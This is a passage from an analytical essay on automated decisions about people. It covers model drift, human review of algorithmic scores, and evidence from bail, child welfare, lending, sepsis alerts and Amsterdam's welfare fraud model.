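| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, alone or with limited supervision | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

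If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would also have to show that the combination works. It would test this in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the algorithm. It would go ahead only if the algorithm improved the officials' decisions and they could oversee it as intended. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green's model for this is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

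Drift can move a system from the top row of this table to the bottom while officials keep using it as before. Green would require agencies to plan how they will monitor human oversight after adoption, partly because judges' use of algorithms has changed over time. The approval would also need an expiry date or a renewal trigger, for the same reason that a dated bias audit does.

### Against predictive optimization

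*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) objects more strongly, but to a narrower class of systems. It defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future, then using that prediction to decide how to treat them. Credit scores and pretrial risk tools usually fit this definition, but Robodebt's fixed rule doesn't.

The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail, including COMPAS and the online lender Upstart. They judged these systems by their developers' own claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and concluded that seven flaws undermine those claims. They consider any such system "illegitimate by default" unless its developer can show how it avoids the flaws.

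Some of the flaws in automated decisions about people would exist even if the world never changed. For example, developers often have to predict a stand-in for what they care about, such as arrests instead of crimes. Drift makes several of the other flaws worse.

One objection to automating these decisions is that the people a model judges differ from those in its training data. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, was developed using 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the training data, and courts detain too many people as a result. If the difference were pure label shift, with the rate falling from 10 to 1 per cent, a defendant with a score of 30 per cent would have a true risk of under 4 per cent. A court that kept using the tool while its own rate fell that far over the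 years would make the same mistake.

Decisions can also cause drift. If a lender charges riskier applicants more, some will default because of the higher payments, and a model trained on the results will rate similar people as riskier still. In another example, a hiring tool assesses members of a small group badly, so they stop applying, and the employer has even less data on them for the tool's next version.

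A model may also become less accurate because people learn what it rewards. Some borrowers take out shop credit cards they don't need in order to raise their scores, which doesn't make them more likely to repay. Defendants can give milder answers to the COMPAS questionnaire, which asks whether they agree that a hungry person has a right to steal. People who know how the system works gain the most from this.

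Predictions of social outcomes are poor even without drift. Upstart warned that its models might not predict repayment accurately in adverse economic conditions, which is when a mistaken refusal or an unaffordable loan could do the most harm.

A fair system must let people contest decisions, but explanations and appeals reduce the savings from automation. Drift increases the number of wrong decisions that people have reason to contest.

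The evidence for this argument is uneven. The researchers found concrete evidence of six of the seven flaws in COMPAS. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, their evidence on all seven is partial or circumstantial, which they attribute to companies' secrecy and a lack of research. The researchers are also too pessimistic about technical fixes in at least one case. A court that recorded its own reoffending rate could correct the scores for label shift with one multiplication, although it would still need outcomes for the people it detained.

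Wang and colleagues suggest several alternatives. An organisation could study the effects of its decisions instead of just predicting outcomes, or deal with the shortage that makes selection necessary. It could also choose at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lottery would help reveal drift, because the organisation would see outcomes for people a model would have rejected.

Another option is to use simple public categories, as the United States did for early COVID-19 vaccines, when health workers and older people were among the first to be eligible. Categories can become outdated too. For example, an income limit for a benefit excludes more people as inflation raises wages, but anyone can see the limit and argue for changing it.

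### Bail decisions in New York

The opposing view starts from the weaknesses of human judgement. Two judges may treat similar defendants differently, and Green cites studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Human judgement can also become outdated. A judge who learned to assess defendants before courts sent reminders may still overestimate how likely defendants are to miss a hearing, and nobody checks her estimates against what happens. On this view, a model should be compared with the process it would replace.

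The most influential evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which studied New York City defendants arrested between November 2008 and November 2013. According to the 2017 working paper, 758,027 defendants faced a decision on pretrial release. The researchers trained their model on about 444,000 of them, tested it on about 111,000 and set aside about 203,000 for a final test. The model used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race.

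New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the model predicted failure to appear. The paper calls this outcome "crime" for short, which makes its headline results easy to misread.

Judges released almost half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest. Of those they released, 56 per cent failed to appear. Judges may have underestimated the risk, or they may have known it and been reluctant to jail people. The 56 per cent figure also excludes the defendants they detained, whose outcomes are missing.

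Kleinberg and colleagues addressed the missing outcomes by comparing lenient judges with stricter ones. Within a courthouse and period, which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants. The next fifth detained a further 6.6 per cent, and failures to appear were 9.9 per cent lower.

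The researchers then took the people the most lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and detained those the model ranked riskiest until they had detained the same extra 6.6 per cent as the stricter judges. Failures fell by 20.1 per cent. Because this test only moves people from release to detention, the researchers didn't have to guess what any detained person would have done. If the stricter judges had followed the model's ranking, they could have achieved their own result by detaining an extra 2.8 per cent.

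A model that took over all the decisions would also release some people whom judges had detained. For them, the researchers assumed the same rate of failure as for similar defendants whom judges had released. On that assumption, the outcomes for every 1,000 defendants would be roughly:

| | Detained | Fail to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' decisions | 264 | 113 |
| Model, with the same number detained | 264 | 85 |
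| Model, with the same number of failures | 154 | 113 |

The published version puts these gains at up to 24.7 per cent fewer failures or a detention rate up to 41.9 per cent lower.

The assumption could be wrong, because a judge may see a warning sign that isn't in the data. The researchers therefore tested the most pessimistic case, in which everyone detained by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. The model would still have reduced failures to appear by about 14 per cent, or detention by about 18.5 per cent. But the size of its advantage depends heavily on what is assumed about detained people, whose outcomes nobody saw.

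In another test, the researchers trained a model to predict what judges would decide and released defendants in the order it ranked them. The model did better than the judges. If judges had been making good use of facts missing from the data, the model should have done worse. The researchers conclude that whatever swayed judges in individual cases, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance, was mostly noise.

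These results come from a simulation in which everyone follows the model. The main test largely excludes drift by design, because the researchers split one set of cases at random, so the test cases had the same mix of people and the same link between records and behaviour as the training cases. The researchers also tried training on an earlier period and testing on a later one, but all the data end in 2013. In 2020 New York abolished money bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, which changed which defendants could be detained. The study can't show whether a model from 2013 would still have outperformed judges after that.

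### Why the UK loosened its rule

The UK's move in 2025 from a general prohibition to permission with safeguards reflects some of the same thinking. In 2021 a taskforce of three Conservative MPs advised the government to abolish Article 22. It argued that compulsory human review made routine automation costly and impractical. It also thought the article restricted the wrong decisions, because it could allow a wrong or biased output if a person reviewed it, but might prohibit an automated decision that was better than a person's.

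Most people who answered a government consultation opposed abolishing the rule on automated decisions, so ministers proposed to drop its general prohibition but keep the safeguards. They argued that the rule was unclear and allowed automation on too few legal grounds, which discouraged uses that could help the economy and public services. Their bill lapsed before the 2024 election, and the Labour government that followed enacted a similar reform.

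The taskforce was right that a reviewer's involvement is a poor test of whether a decision is sound, as the case of the loan officer with a drifted score illustrates. But the new articles don't replace that test with a comparison of results, so a lender can automate its refusals without showing, at the start or later, that its model makes fewer mistakes than its officers did.

### How each side answers the other

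Wang and colleagues answer the bail study well by arguing that a better ranking of defendants may not lead to the best decision. Courts can also reduce failures to appear by sending reminders. If reminders prevented a quarter of the 113 failures in the table, they would match the model's gain without ranking defendants or changing who is detained. Critics can add that results in court would depend on both the model's advice and how judges react to it, and the simulation did not measure this combined effect.

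Simple formulas are another alternative to machine learning, besides unaided judgement. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid, who recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants. On average, participants predicted reoffending correctly 62 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for COMPAS. According to Wang and colleagues, Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula with two inputs did almost as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. If a court can get similar accuracy from a rule that defendants can understand, the case for a complicated model is weak. But the experiment did not involve judges in a courtroom, so it is poor evidence of how accurate judges are.

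Defenders of automation can reply that most of the seven flaws affect people too. A loan officer never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. She may have trained in a different town or a better economy, and she may not know her real reasons for a refusal. Applicants also learn what to say to her. Wang and colleagues concede that a predictive system may be legitimate if every alternative either shares its flaws or causes other serious harm. That test is hard to apply without examining the human process as closely as the model.

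Delay can also cause harm. If the bail simulation is roughly right, a court that spends a year on experiments and public hearings will detain many people in that year whom it could safely have released. Green's procedure would prevent some harmful systems and postpone some useful ones, so its value depends on how common each kind is.

### Who should have to prove what

Green would keep the existing process, or a simpler one, until an organisation has made the case for a model, and so would Wang and colleagues. The UK's new rules usually let a lender start using a model without making that case. The difference is partly one of scope, because Green's proposal covers governments, and Wang and colleagues accept a lower standard for private firms and for minor decisions such as who sees a travel advertisement.

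Evidence about how often new systems improve on what they replace could narrow the rest of the disagreement. A demanding approval procedure would mostly delay improvements if nine in ten new systems were better, but would mostly prevent harm if only three in ten were. Estimating that rate requires studies of systems in actual use. Liu's study of Cook County found an improvement in Chicago but no detectable effect in the suburbs. A few such studies can't establish a general success rate.

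Even if the success rate were high, people would still have to decide how many wrongful refusals to accept for the sake of faster or more accurate decisions overall. But whatever the rate, there is good reason to put the burden of proof on the organisation, because only it holds the records. It could still be allowed to start automating decisions quickly, if it had to publish a comparison soon afterwards and keep it up to date.

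### Comparing once or repeatedly

Drift is a reason to compare a model's decisions with those of staff repeatedly. Suppose a benefit office tests an eligibility model and finds that it gets 10 per cent of cases wrong, while staff get 15 per cent wrong. Two years later the rules and the claimants have changed, and the model gets 20 per cent wrong while staff still get 15 per cent wrong. The original test was sound, but an office that still relies on it will choose the model even though staff now make fewer errors.

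By then the office may have no staff left to compare with the model, or only staff who are out of practice. The bail study depended on judges with different standards hearing similar cases. Full automation would also make a study like that hard to repeat, because that variation disappears if one model applies one threshold to everyone.

The office could keep comparing its staff with the model by sending 500 of every 10,000 cases, chosen at random, to staff who don't see the score. Auditors would then establish the right answer in those cases and in a sample of the cases the model decided. Chance would typically move the staff's error rate by about 1.6 percentage points, so a five-point gap between the staff's and the model's error rates would stand out, but a one-point gap would not. Lenders and courts would find this comparison harder because they are missing some outcomes.

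Such a comparison should also cover more than error rates. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems (2025)* argues for evaluating the introduction of a decision system as an intervention, instead of focusing on an isolated prediction task. The benefit office would then check whether eligible people received their money sooner, as well as whether the model classified them correctly.

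Where people make the final decision, the office would also need to know whether they improve on the model when they overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) presents methods for measuring this even when some outcomes are missing. Repeating such measurements would show whether the value of human discretion changes as a model drifts.

### Decisions that may be owed to a person

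Some people would object to automated sentencing even if the model were always more accurate than judges. Waldron's argument from dignity supports this objection, as does Green's view that decisions under broad standards need a person who can weigh conflicting aims in an individual case.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly agree. They chose bail because the law made the decision depend on a prediction, and they warn against applying their conclusion to sentencing, which also involves deterrence, retribution and remorse. Green likewise accepts that algorithms may suit pure prediction problems, but thinks judges in pretrial cases must balance risk against other considerations. They therefore disagree about whether bail is a pure prediction problem. The answer depends partly on the law, and New York's was unusually narrow, since most states also asked judges to consider public safety.

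Evidence can't settle whether a defendant is owed a judge's personal attention, but it can test whether that attention makes decisions more accurate. The success of the imitation judge counts against that claim in New York. Under the bail study's main assumption, keeping judges in charge put an estimated 110 or so more people in jail for every 1,000 defendants. Anyone who thinks a personal decision justifies this must be willing to defend that view to those 110 people, most of whom would have come back to court.

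## Whether human reviewers notice that a model has drifted

A judge or loan officer who personally reviews a case might protect people from drift in two ways. She might spot that one score is wrong, for instance because it rests on an income of €300 a month and the applicant's payslip shows €3,000. Or she might notice that wrong scores have become more common than last year and warn someone who can withdraw the model. Noticing the increase is much harder, and fewer experiments have tested whether people can do it.

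### Why an increase in errors is hard to notice

Suppose the error rate of a benefit office's model rises from 5 to 8 per cent. A reviewer who checks 100 cases a month and recognises every error will find about five a month before the change and eight after it. But even before the change, she would have found eight or more errors in about one month out of eight by chance.

To be reasonably sure of the difference, she needs many more cases. By the usual standard, a test should give a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time and detect a real change 80 per cent of the time. If p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ the new one, the number of cases she must check in each period is roughly

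n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to those two percentages. For a rise from 5 to 8 per cent,

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 = 1,055

One reviewer would need more than ten months of cases from before the change and as many from after it. Twenty reviewers who pooled their results would have enough in about half a month.

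Nobody recognises every error, though. If the true error rate rises from 5 to 8 per cent, a reviewer who catches half the errors will see a rise from 2.5 to 4 per cent, and would need almost 2,200 cases in each period to detect it. If she comes to trust the model more, and so catches fewer errors, she may see no rise at all. For example, if she catches 80 per cent of errors in the first year and 50 per cent in the second, she will find errors in 4 per cent of cases in both years.

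A benefit officer can work out the right answer from the evidence in front of her. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes such diagnostic tasks from prognostic ones, which concern what someone will do. If a borrower with a predicted default risk of 10 per cent defaults, the prediction may still have been right, because one in ten such borrowers would be expected to default. A loan officer therefore cannot count errors case by case.

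Automation bias makes drift harder to notice. It leads reviewers to miss problems the system did not flag (errors of omission) and to act on wrong recommendations even when other information contradicts them (errors of commission). Some people have the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and stop following a system once they have seen it make mistakes. They may reject a drifted model's bad advice, but they will also reject good advice.

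### Child welfare calls in Allegheny County

The closest field evidence comes from Allegheny County, the exception that Green acknowledged. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of items from public records into a score from 1 to 20. One of the tool's models predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and the other predicts whether somebody will report the child again. Staff see the highest score that either model gives to any child on the call. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

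After the launch, the county found that some scores were wrong. Database queries had incorrectly returned zeros for some of the models' inputs, so the calculation could omit a family's history. Most scores were still correct or nearly so. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, including 19 months before the launch. They excluded calls that the law required staff to investigate.

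Staff investigated 66 per cent of all calls labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those the tool had labelled mandatory by mistake, even though they needed a supervisor's approval each time they departed from a label.

Staff did better when scores were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate calls that should have had a mandatory label whatever score the tool displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Later outcomes also supported their choices. In the same 11–15 band, the county opened a case for the family after more than half of the investigated calls with underestimated scores, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated calls.

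Staff were much worse at correcting scores that were too high. Outside the top band, they investigated about as often whether or not the score was an overestimate. A fault that exaggerated risk could therefore have sent investigators to many families who did not need a visit, with little resistance from staff.

Staff had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all this helped staff correct so many scores, but the researchers could not vary any of it to find out how much. They also note that the recalculated scores are an imperfect standard, because some records had changed since the call, for example when the county identified a different person as the perpetrator.

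The study is good evidence that experienced staff can correct individual scores, but it doesn't show that they noticed the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that staff might have detected it if the tool had displayed its inputs, which suggests that nobody detected it. Staff handled thousands of calls individually, often sensibly, while the queries kept returning zeros.

The type of fault also matters, because the zeros contradicted records that staff could open. If removals had instead become half as common, the inputs would have matched the records but the scores would have been too high, and staff corrected that kind of error least.

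Whether judges correct an error can also depend on its direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

### Recruiters and bankers who knew about the bias

Allegheny's staff did not know that some scores were wrong. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether something close to a warning would help. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan.

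The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task or played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

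The warning had no detectable effect on how far the professionals followed the advice. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those advised by the fair model showed no such preference, while the generic model led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians.

Even when the model rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by following either model every time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, since they often overrode the advice in favour of applicants they personally preferred. The model still influenced enough close choices to reverse the overall pattern.

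The experiment was an online game with small payments, so it is only a rough guide to what a bank's staff would do. Participants received no feedback on their choices, and the models did not change during the experiment. Still, the result is discouraging for a lender that plans to deal with drift by telling its officers about it. An officer who hears that scores for southern applicants are too high may still let those scores influence her, unless the lender also gives her a corrected number.

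Experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, which Gaudeul and colleagues cite, point to a different weakness. Participants in the Netherlands received a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But in a second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, which the researchers call selective adherence.

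When the researchers repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, they did not find selective adherence. They suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If that is right, officials can resist selective adherence, but perhaps only while a scandal is fresh in their minds. Where it does occur, reviewers are least likely to question the errors that fairness drift produces, because a score that has become too harsh on a stereotyped group will look plausible to them.

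### Advice that gets worse partway through

Chess offers a more direct test of whether people notice a change. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Shaoshan Liu, 2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 100 people each judged 30 chess positions with help from an AI. For one group, the AI's advice was right 80 per cent of the time for the first 20 positions and 20 per cent for the last ten.

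| Positions | Quality of the AI's advice | Players' final choices that were good moves |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 80% | 69.6% |
| 21–25 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 26–30 | 20% | 32.8% |

In the first five positions after the change, the players did about as well as if they had followed the AI every time. Their own first choices, made before they saw the advice, did not measurably worsen, so the loss came from how they used the advice. They then began to adapt, but of the 48 players whose earlier results were good enough to compare, only four got back to 90 per cent of their previous level.

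This change was much larger than most drift. By the formula above, which is rough for small samples, someone who knew the right moves would need only about seven positions in each period to detect a rise in errors from 20 to 80 per cent. The players had ten positions after the change but recovered less than a quarter of what they had lost. A loan officer faces a much smaller change and doesn't learn the outcomes for months or years.

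Experience helps people resist wrong AI advice to some extent. Shaoshan Liu also reanalysed a study of 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology, who made 24 judgements each. On the five where the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell from 51.0 per cent before they saw its advice to 43.9 per cent afterwards. In a similar study, where people without special expertise judged art, accuracy fell from 51.2 to 34.0 per cent. The dermatology group kept a correct first judgement about 85 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted it. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they changed their minds only about 10 per cent of the time. They may have resisted bad advice mainly because they were reluctant to take any advice.

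Liu's paper is a single-author preprint, and Liu devised the measures while looking at the same data. None of these tasks involved a decision about a person. The chess result is still the most relevant, because the researchers controlled when the advice got worse and by how much.

People may also question a system less over weeks of use. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a month-long study in which people discussed misinformation with an AI. Passive agreement rose from 23.0 to 28.5 per cent by the fourth week, while independent thinking stayed at around 7 per cent. Participants did not learn the AI's methods for detecting false claims. Checking news differs from judging loan applications, but the result supports a concern that De-Arteaga and colleagues raise about Allegheny County. Staff there had learned to read the records before they had a score, but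 staff who join later may never learn to do so and would be less able to tell when the score is wrong.

### Updates that make a reviewer's experience obsolete

After months with a model, a reviewer may learn where it tends to fail. An update can make that knowledge misleading even if it makes the model more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned that she can trust a model's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then replaces the model with one that is right 98 per cent of the time instead of 95. The new model's errors are among elderly patients, but the doctor continues to trust its predictions about them.

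The researchers tested this with an online game. Workers inspected 150 objects for defects with the help of an AI called Marvin, which was right 80 per cent of the time at first. They could accept its answer, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect check, in which case they neither gained nor lost money on that object. Accepting every answer would have earned nothing on average, since 0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16. To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin failed, for instance on objects that were both blue and square.

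After 75 objects, some workers received an update that was right 85 per cent of the time. If the update only removed errors, so that Marvin failed only on small blue squares, the workers earned more. If it introduced new errors, they earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate version, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

Such updates are common. Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as

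compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

Researchers trained credit-risk models on 200 examples and then on 5,000. For one type of model, the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 0.66, meaning that the new model got wrong about a third of the cases the earlier one had got right. Adding a moderate penalty for these new errors during training made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy.

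Workers in the game eventually adapted to the update, but they learned after every object whether they had been right, and a simple rule described all of Marvin's errors. The manager in the hiring example would have neither advantage, since she never learns how the applicants she rejected would have performed. She may also feel more confident than a newcomer because she has used the tool for a year.

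### When a person and a model do better together

In most of these examples, the person is there to improve on the model. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to find out how often that happens. It measures differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

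| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against a person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone did better than the person | −0.54 |

The AI usually helped the person, but when the AI was better than the person, the two together did worse than the AI alone. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. With pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

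The meta-analysis does not show that human review protects against drift, because it compared different experiments, each with its own AI, and did not follow the same people as their AI got worse. If officers are right 75 per cent of the time and a model's accuracy falls from 80 per cent to 70, the officers become the better judges, but their review may not start to help straight away. The chess players did not immediately become better at knowing when to trust the advice.

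The officer's judgement may also be as outdated as the model, as with the judge who learned her job before courts sent reminders. If so, combining the two would not produce an up-to-date decision. Review is more promising when the drift comes from a corrupted input or a supplier's update, because neither affects the officer's judgement.

These experiments predate today's language models, and researchers mostly ran them on their own platforms with tasks they chose. The results also varied widely, so they are a poor basis for predicting whether review helps in a particular office, though they are a reason to test it there.

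### The conditions under which review helped

Some of the conditions that people propose for effective review have much more evidence behind them than others.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Information the model did not produce | Present in Allegheny County, where review corrected many scores; nobody has isolated its effect there |
| A judgement made before seeing the score | Tested in laboratory tasks, where it gave partial protection |
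| Enough time | De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research linking time pressure to overreliance; not tested on drift |
| Feedback on whether decisions were right | Workers with immediate feedback adapted to an update in Bansal and colleagues' game; professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for it |
| Freedom to override | Present in Allegheny County, where it helped, and in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where it did not prevent discrimination |
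| Pooled records of overrides | Recommended, but not tested in any of these studies |

An organisation could immediately start asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the model's advice. Shaoshan Liu cites a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance. One of the designs asked for the person's own answer first. But the people who judged art and skin conditions had also given their own answer first, and wrong advice still made them less accurate. Organisations could also give advice only on request. According to Liu, a 2025 study by Nair and colleagues found that people were less susceptible to misleading advice if they had asked for it.

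Reviewers need feedback that shows them which of the model's answers were wrong. Liu reanalysed an experiment in which a tutorial taught people to assess their own performance at logic problems. Those who had misjudged themselves became more realistic, with their average error falling from 1.67 to 1.14, but the tutorial did not improve people's results when the AI was wrong. In an article for The Parliament Magazine, researchers reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even when they were given an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Bansal and colleagues gave workers more specific feedback, telling them at once which of Marvin's answers were wrong. A lender can provide such feedback, after a delay, for the loans it makes, but not for the applications it refuses.

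The evidence is less clear on whether showing a model's confidence helps. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that participants relied on an AI more appropriately when they could see how confident it was, while written explanations changed little. Vaccaro and colleagues, across many more experiments, found no significant effect from either. This may matter little for drift, because the same outdated model calculates the confidence. After defaults halved, the lender's software would show an applicant scored at 35 per cent as a clear refusal, although her true risk is now just under the 20 per cent limit.

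Letting reviewers override a model helps only when they have a sound reason to do so. Allegheny's staff had the correct records, so their overrides tended to improve decisions. The recruiters and bankers had no information beyond what the model used, and they relied on their own preferences instead. Organisations that want reviewers to catch errors should therefore give them independent evidence before giving them discretion to override.

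### What a lender can learn from override records

A change in the total override rate is a weak signal of drift, although the 2011 guidance for US banks treated frequent overrides as a sign that a model probably needed revision. Suppose staff override 33 per cent of sound mandatory labels and 43 per cent of wrong ones, which is close to the pattern in Allegheny County. If a fault makes one label in ten wrong, the override rate rises only from 33 to 34 per cent. By the formula above, the county would need about 35,000 labels in each period to detect this increase, three times the number of calls in the study.

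Looking at the affected families separately would work far better. If the wrong labels all belonged to families with one type of record, the override rate for that group would rise from 33 to 43 per cent, and about 370 labels in each period would be enough to detect the rise. It is hard to know which group to examine, but reviewers can help by recording why they overrode each score. An engineer who read fifty notes mentioning a missing family history would turn to the database queries much sooner than one who saw only a percentage.

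A reviewer's agreement with the model is harder to interpret. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if a person's first judgement matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether she relied on the advice. An ordinary override record is even less informative because it doesn't include her first judgement. A loan officer who upholds the model's refusal may have reached the same conclusion herself or deferred to the model.

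A lender could find out whether its officers disagree with the model more often than before by having them record a judgement before they see the score. Suppose disagreement has risen from 15 to 20 per cent of cases, and officers accept the model's answer in half of those cases in both periods. Overrides would rise from 7.5 to 10 per cent of cases, and the lender would need about 2,000 cases in each period to detect the change. It would need about 900 in each if it compared the recorded judgements instead. An increase in disagreement would justify an investigation, though it would not prove that the model had drifted, since the officers' standards might have changed instead.

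Override rates can also mislead because reviewers may be biased. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which Kentucky judges making bail decisions overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A lender that retrained its model to imitate such overrides would build the reviewers' bias into the model. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing overrides for bias.

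To tell good overrides from bad ones, the lender needs to know whether the borrowers repaid, which it eventually learns when an officer approves someone the model would have refused. If these borrowers used to default about as often as their scores predicted and now default half as often as predicted, the model may have started to overestimate risk. The officers may also have become better at choosing exceptions, so the lender would need to check whether they had started to approve a different kind of applicant.

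## Whether monitoring catches drift in time and retraining repairs it

A lender that waits for repayments learns about drift late. Hospitals and benefit offices can get faster signals, and in two cases those signals led people to switch a model off.

### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

Alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use to identify patients with possible sepsis, rose by 43 per cent early in the pandemic. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020 and aligned the counts by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

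| Weeks since the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

The share in the last column rose partly because hospitals cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even if the model had kept issuing 953 alerts a day, the drop in patients would have raised the share to about 14 per cent by week 3. But the model also issued 410 more alerts a day than before.

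Those extra alerts may have been correct. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found sepsis in 28.2 per cent of hospital stays by patients with COVID-19 at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they add that even correct alerts might have been of limited use because hospitals built many of their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections. Their study is good evidence that the patients and the model's outputs changed, but it doesn't establish that the model became less accurate.

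The University of Michigan paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses reported getting too many. A daily count of alerts could have prompted questions sooner. By week 2 the 24 hospitals had 1,042 alerts a day, compared with about 640 if the same share of patients had triggered them as before. The population stability index would have helped less. Calculated on two bands, alert and no alert, it was only 0.03 in week 2 and 0.10 in week 3, far below the usual alarm threshold of 0.25.

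The nurses noticed because unwanted alerts interrupted their work. If the model had started to miss patients with sepsis instead, they would have had fewer interruptions and less reason to complain.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine, a choice caseworkers had made until then. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model using data from the city. Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, excluding gender and nationality, and referred anyone who scored above 0.56 to investigators. The city wanted the share of people wrongly flagged to be the same in every group.

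| What the city tested | Whom it wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers' own selection | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 | Men and people without Dutch nationality; people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as others |
| Corrected model, on the same applications | Men, as before, but with little difference by nationality |
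| Corrected model, in live use from June to August 2023 | Women, by 22 per cent, and Dutch nationals |

The city made the correction by reweighting the training data. Among applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse among applicants whose cases had not deserved it. This weakened the link the model could learn between an applicant's background and a faulty application, but it also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

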